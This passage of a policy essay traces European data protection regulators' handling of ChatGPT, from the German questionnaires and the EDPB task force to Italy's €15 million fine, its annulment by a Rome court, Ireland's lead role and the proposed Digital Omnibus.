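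The second round of questions was narrower and more detailed than the first. It concentrated on whether OpenAI processed personal data lawfully, above all specially protected data such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin, and on whether people could access their data and have it corrected or erased. The authorities also asked whether OpenAI reliably recognises personal data, both in training and in use. The other questions depend on this one, because a company cannot filter out, correct or delete personal data that it fails to recognise.

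The choice of subjects suggests that the first answers had not satisfied the authorities on the legal basis or on correction, but it does not show that the authorities had found a breach. Roßnagel wrote in his report for 2023 that the review was unfinished at the end of the year, though it had already revealed some features that called for further critical questions.

### Ireland, and a review without a published result

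Loschelder said in November 2023 that an OpenAI office in Ireland would not end the German review, because the authorities were assessing ChatGPT's past as well as its present. They would also remain responsible for ChatGPT in Germany, in cooperation with the lead authority. Roßnagel likewise expected the close cooperation the GDPR requires to keep the authorities' approach consistent after such a move.

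The argument is convincing for data that OpenAI collected and used before the Irish office took over in February 2024, but much weaker for the running service. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explained that observers expected the Irish authority to take the main responsibility for overseeing OpenAI from then on. A German authority could still finish its inquiry into what OpenAI had already done, but it had lost much of its influence over what the company did next.

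In June 2024 Oliver Stirböck, a member of Hesse's state parliament for the liberal FDP, asked the state government how it rated OpenAI's answers. In August the interior minister, Roman Poseck, declined to assess them and left that to the independent commissioner. Stirböck had also asked eight other questions, including some about health data, training on users' chats and possible sanctions. Poseck answered all eight together and wrote only about the state's own staff. He said that they had to follow data protection law, that the government would draft model rules for them, and that teachers already had a handout on AI.

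No final German decision appears in Hesse's report for 2023, Kugelmann's foreword to his report for 2024 or Digital Policy Alert's entry on the Hessian case. The entry lists the case as under investigation, but its last event dates from October 2023, and neither report covers 2025. Authorities can also close a case without announcing it, so the review may have ended.

Kugelmann's foreword to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2024* (2025) makes it unlikely that the authorities had settled the main issues by then. At the end of 2024 the DSK set up a permanent working group on AI, which he leads with his colleague from Baden-Württemberg. He wrote that its subjects include the collection of training data, training with personal data and the rights of the people concerned, which are largely the questions the authorities had put to OpenAI in 2023. The group is also examining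 whether unlawful training makes it unlawful to use the finished model, which could affect every German company and public body with a chatbot.

In the meantime, the authorities turned to organisations that want to use AI. In its guidance of May 2024, the DSK explained how such organisations, for example a hospital or town hall, could choose and set up a system. The guidance did not focus on training models, and it did not resolve the case against OpenAI.

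### Schleswig-Holstein's own use of ChatGPT

While Hansen's authority was waiting for OpenAI's answers, the government of the same state was preparing to use ChatGPT. The economics ministry wrote to the state chancellery on 21 April 2023, two days after the questionnaire became public. The ministry's staff wanted to use the chatbot for research, drafting speeches and replying to letters. In early May the chancellery's officials recommended approval in *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen* (2023), concluding that the administration could use ChatGPT with legal certainty and without major restrictions.

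The recommendation came with ten conditions, based largely on a 2022 state law on the use of AI in public administration. The officials classed ChatGPT as an assistance system, the lowest level of automation they considered, and left the final decision and the responsibility to each public body. Staff were not to enter secret information, personal data they could not publish, or material to which others held the rights. They could not use the chatbot to assess someone's personality or work performance, or to predict crime. They also could not turn its output directly into an official decision, though they could use it to help draft the reasons for one.

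Staff also had to check ChatGPT's output against an independent source, label it as written with ChatGPT, and keep both the prompt and the answer on file. The officials said the label was needed because the text might contain a hidden watermark, which outsiders could use to "expose" the administration as a secret user of ChatGPT. Staff had to use work accounts instead of private ones.

The chancellery was nearly as cautious about personal data as the regulators. It advised staff to assume that anything they typed could later reach other users, even though OpenAI let users opt out of training. It thought a contract with OpenAI and safeguards for transfers to the United States could make the use of personal data lawful, but would take more effort than the benefit justified.

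The recommendation and the inquiry do not conflict legally, because the chancellery was deciding what its own staff could type, while Hansen was examining what OpenAI did with everybody's data. But the officials did not mention her inquiry, and their conditions could not fix any fault in the training. Roßnagel's later advice in Hesse was stricter. He wrote that organisations should not use an application if there are fundamental doubts about whether its provider processes data lawfully or respects people's rights, until someone has resolved those doubts.

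## The European task force and how the cases ended

On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order, the Garante described its action to the other supervisory authorities at an online meeting of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The members decided that day to set up a task force on ChatGPT. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the task force was to exchange information and foster cooperation on possible enforcement actions. It could not give OpenAI orders, fine it or stop a national authority from acting alone. Joining was voluntary, and the members kept their discussion of ChatGPT confidential. They also agreed to prepare a mandate for one of the Board's expert groups to work on generative AI in general.

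The Board has much more power when authorities disagree over a draft decision, and it used that power at the same meeting. The Irish authority, which leads on Meta, had drafted a decision on Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. Several other authorities objected, and they could not agree with Ireland on whether the final decision had to include a fine, an order to make the transfers comply with the law, or both. The Board settled the dispute by a vote with one abstention. Ireland had to issue a final decision on that basis within a month of receiving the Board's (EDPB, 2023). It fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR, and Meta was still fighting it in the Irish courts in 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

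The Board could not have made this kind of decision about ChatGPT in April 2023 because OpenAI had no lead authority to prepare a draft to which the others could object. Each national authority could act alone, and the task force was a way to keep them from contradicting one another.

On 16 January 2024 the Board gave the task force a fuller mandate, set out in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The authorities were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate public statements about that enforcement, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. The Board also wanted a published report on interim results.

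### The report of May 2024

The report is dated 23 May 2024 and covers investigations up to February of that year. Its positions "reflect the common denominator" among the authorities, as quoted in *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (Varley, 2024). They were preliminary and did not prejudge any authority's own analysis, so a German authority could have gone further or come to a different conclusion.

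On lawfulness, the authorities looked separately at the collection of training data, its preparation, the training itself, users' prompts, ChatGPT's answers, and training on prompts. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, and the authorities went over what this requires without deciding whether OpenAI met the requirements. They gave safeguards a "special role", because good safeguards can tip the balance of interests in the company's favour. The law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, lists the four examples in the report:

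- setting precise criteria for what to collect
- leaving out certain categories of data
- leaving out certain sources, such as public social media profiles
- deleting or anonymising personal data that the company has scraped from the web

OpenAI has to prove that the measures it chooses work. The authorities were stricter about specially protected data, such as information about health. They accepted that nobody can examine every item in a huge scraped dataset, but not that people had released such data for any use simply by posting it. They wanted OpenAI to filter out this data during and after collection. In the earlier example of a woman who writes about her brother's depression on a forum, OpenAI would have to try to keep the post out of the training set.

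According to the section on fairness, OpenAI cannot make users responsible for data protection by stating in its terms that they are responsible for what they type. If someone pastes a colleague's sick note into a public chatbot, the company must still handle the note lawfully.

On transparency, the authorities thought that the Article 14 exception might spare OpenAI from sending individual notices about scraped data. The exception does not apply to users, and OpenAI has to tell them that it may train on their chats.

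The authorities accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not to supply accurate facts. But users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate, "including information relating to individuals", according to the report as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. OpenAI therefore has to warn them explicitly that the text may be biased or made up. The authorities called such warnings helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, and they did not specify what would be enough. A notice under the chat window would therefore not have been enough for the teacher in Kiel whom ChatGPT falsely calls a thief.

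The task force also wanted OpenAI to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* noted that the company was still steering people who wanted a correction towards erasure. The strictest sentence in the task force's report was that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder wrote that this could have far-reaching consequences, because nobody can simply delete one person's data from a trained model. Under that rule, OpenAI cannot excuse non-compliance by saying that language models just work like this, but a false statement is not automatically a breach, since Article 5 requires only reasonable steps.

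The annex contains a joint questionnaire that several authorities had sent to OpenAI. It covers legal bases, retention periods, security and people's rights, among other subjects, and overlaps heavily with the German questionnaires. William Fry recommended it to other companies as a checklist.

### The question the report left open

The privacy writer Luiza Jarovsky complained that the report avoided a question many readers had, which was whether OpenAI had been allowed to scrape the web for personal data at all. *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* quotes her view that the Board should either explain why legitimate interest works differently for companies that scrape data for AI, or make them comply with the ordinary rules.

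The authorities explained in the report that they could not yet give full results because their investigations were still running. That was a good reason not to declare OpenAI guilty or innocent, but a weaker one for saying so little about the law. They could have said what would make scraping unlawful without finding that OpenAI had done it. A document that dozens of authorities have to agree on tends to leave out whatever they disagree about, and they were most likely to disagree about legitimate interest.

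Global Relay noted reports that several national authorities had been waiting for the task force to finish and make recommendations. After a year, the task force had given them only preliminary views, and its members were still waiting for the results of the national investigations.

### The other national inquiries

Spain's authority had opened an inquiry in the spring of 2023, and France's had received at least five complaints. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. In April 2024, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about ChatGPT's accuracy.

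None of these authorities had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). According to the article, a representative of one authority outside Italy said shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should come out very soon, but it never appeared.

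### OpenAI's Irish establishment

OpenAI's move to Ireland is one likely reason for the silence. The company registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. Registration alone does not create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's single establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, and the DPC was the lead authority for cross-border cases involving OpenAI from then on.

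National authorities could still handle a matter that substantially affected people only in their own country, take urgent provisional measures, or step in if Ireland declined a case. The first power is of little use against a chatbot that works in much the same way across Europe. Urgent measures could still include something like the Italian order of 2023, but only for a limited time.

It was less clear what should happen to cases that were already open. In a footnote to its report, the task force recommended transferring those about continuing infringements to the lead authority. The court in Rome later recorded that several authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The judgment does not name them, so it is uncertain whether any were German. The Garante sent Ireland the part of its case about breaches it considered continuing and kept the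 part about those it considered over.

### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December, as Chiara (2025) recounts. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to the Rome court's summary, the Garante had found that OpenAI

- failed to report the leak of 20 March 2023 to the authority
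- could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began
- gave people inadequate information in its privacy policy
- had no system for checking users' ages
- did not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

The leak had prompted the Garante to act in March 2023, and although it was not among the stated grounds of the order, it became one of the grounds for the fine. Accuracy is missing from the court's summary, although Chiara includes it among the violations. The most likely explanation is that accuracy was the continuing matter that the Garante had passed to Ireland. If so, the objection with the widest implications for language models was not part of the case the Italian court decided.

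OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI had to pay over mass biometric surveillance, but its author found the breaches hard to dispute.

On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high.

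The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the judge relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB wrote that the authority of the new establishment's country takes over any pending proceeding. She noted that the opinion is not binding but treated it as an authoritative guide. She held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed it over in February, because it had not yet made a final decision.

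The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, citing the Board's statement that the issue arises "mainly" with those. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that long-running breaches are just more likely to overlap with a change of establishment. She also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breaches in detail before it could determine which authority had been entitled to investigate them.

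The judgment concerns the decision of November 2024, not the order of March 2023. Its reasoning gives no ground for challenging the earlier order and would not have prevented a German order in April 2023, because OpenAI had no recognised establishment at the time.

In November 2023, German lawyers expected the state authorities to be able to finish reviewing ChatGPT's past even after OpenAI moved to Ireland. The Rome court's reasoning casts doubt on this, because under it the authorities would have had to hand over any case they had not decided by 15 February 2024. An Italian judgment would not bind a German court, but the German court would have to deal with the same EDPB opinion.

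In *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticise the judgment. They argue that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If the Garante cannot act either, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch. Another company could deliberately set up an EU establishment to escape a fine. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, for example. If it set up a recognised EU establishment a month before one of them fined it, that fine and every other pending one would fall.

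The danger is real, but the legal gap may be smaller than Christakis and Monga fear. The Board wrote, in the passage the judge quoted, that the proceeding continues under the new lead authority, which makes sense only if that authority can decide the case. Nobody has tested this, because Ireland has issued no decision on OpenAI's early conduct. Christakis and Monga suggest asking the EU's Court of Justice. The Rome ruling came from a single judge at first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still take the case to Italy's supreme court.

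### What the Irish authority has done

There is no public sign of a formal inquiry into OpenAI by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), even though other authorities have sent it their files. The DPC does much of its work on AI through what it calls supervision, in which companies voluntarily consult it before they launch a product and it tries to change the design. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as separate from formal inquiries.

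The approach has produced results with other companies. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts, and it went ahead in May 2025 after improving its notices and the way people could object. In August 2024 the DPC also asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. It called such training incompatible with the GDPR but did not name the companies. Supervision can prevent harm that a fine two years later cannot, but it usually leaves no published decision that other companies, or the people whose data they used, can rely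 on.

### The Board's opinion on AI models

The Meta case also led the DPC to ask the Board for a general opinion on AI models. In December 2024, the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which analyses the law in more depth than the task force had.

The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through prompts, is insignificant. Some models may pass this test, but Hamburg's view that language models as such store no personal data cannot serve as a general rule.

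The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify both training and using a model, provided the company passes the usual three-step test. The result depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew their data was online. This partly answers Jarovsky's complaint, since the same test applies to AI companies too. The Board did not apply the test to OpenAI or any other company.

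The Board's answer on unlawful training depends on what happens to the model afterwards. A company that uses somebody else's model should check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous and its use involves no further personal data, the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. The German authorities' working group on AI was examining the same issue, and the opinion leaves the group with much to resolve, because a hospital or town hall has little means of checking how OpenAI built a model.

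In February 2025 the Board widened the ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and decided to set up a quick response team for urgent matters. By then the authorities were already dealing with DeepSeek, so a task force for ChatGPT alone made little sense.

### The plan to write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) presents it as a package to cut companies' compliance costs.

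The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new article would expressly allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies already rely on this basis, but lawyers dispute whether they may. People would keep their right to object. The Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, but it wants to make AI training easier through new rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name.

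Ireland's minister Helen McEntee defended the agreement as a simplification that keeps high privacy standards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) called it "digital expropriation" of Europeans to benefit AI companies. That description is too strong if the balancing test remains, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. But the change would make it much harder to argue, as Ruschemeier did in 2023, that scraping the web for training generally fails this test.

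Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections that Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote was not necessarily about AI. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.
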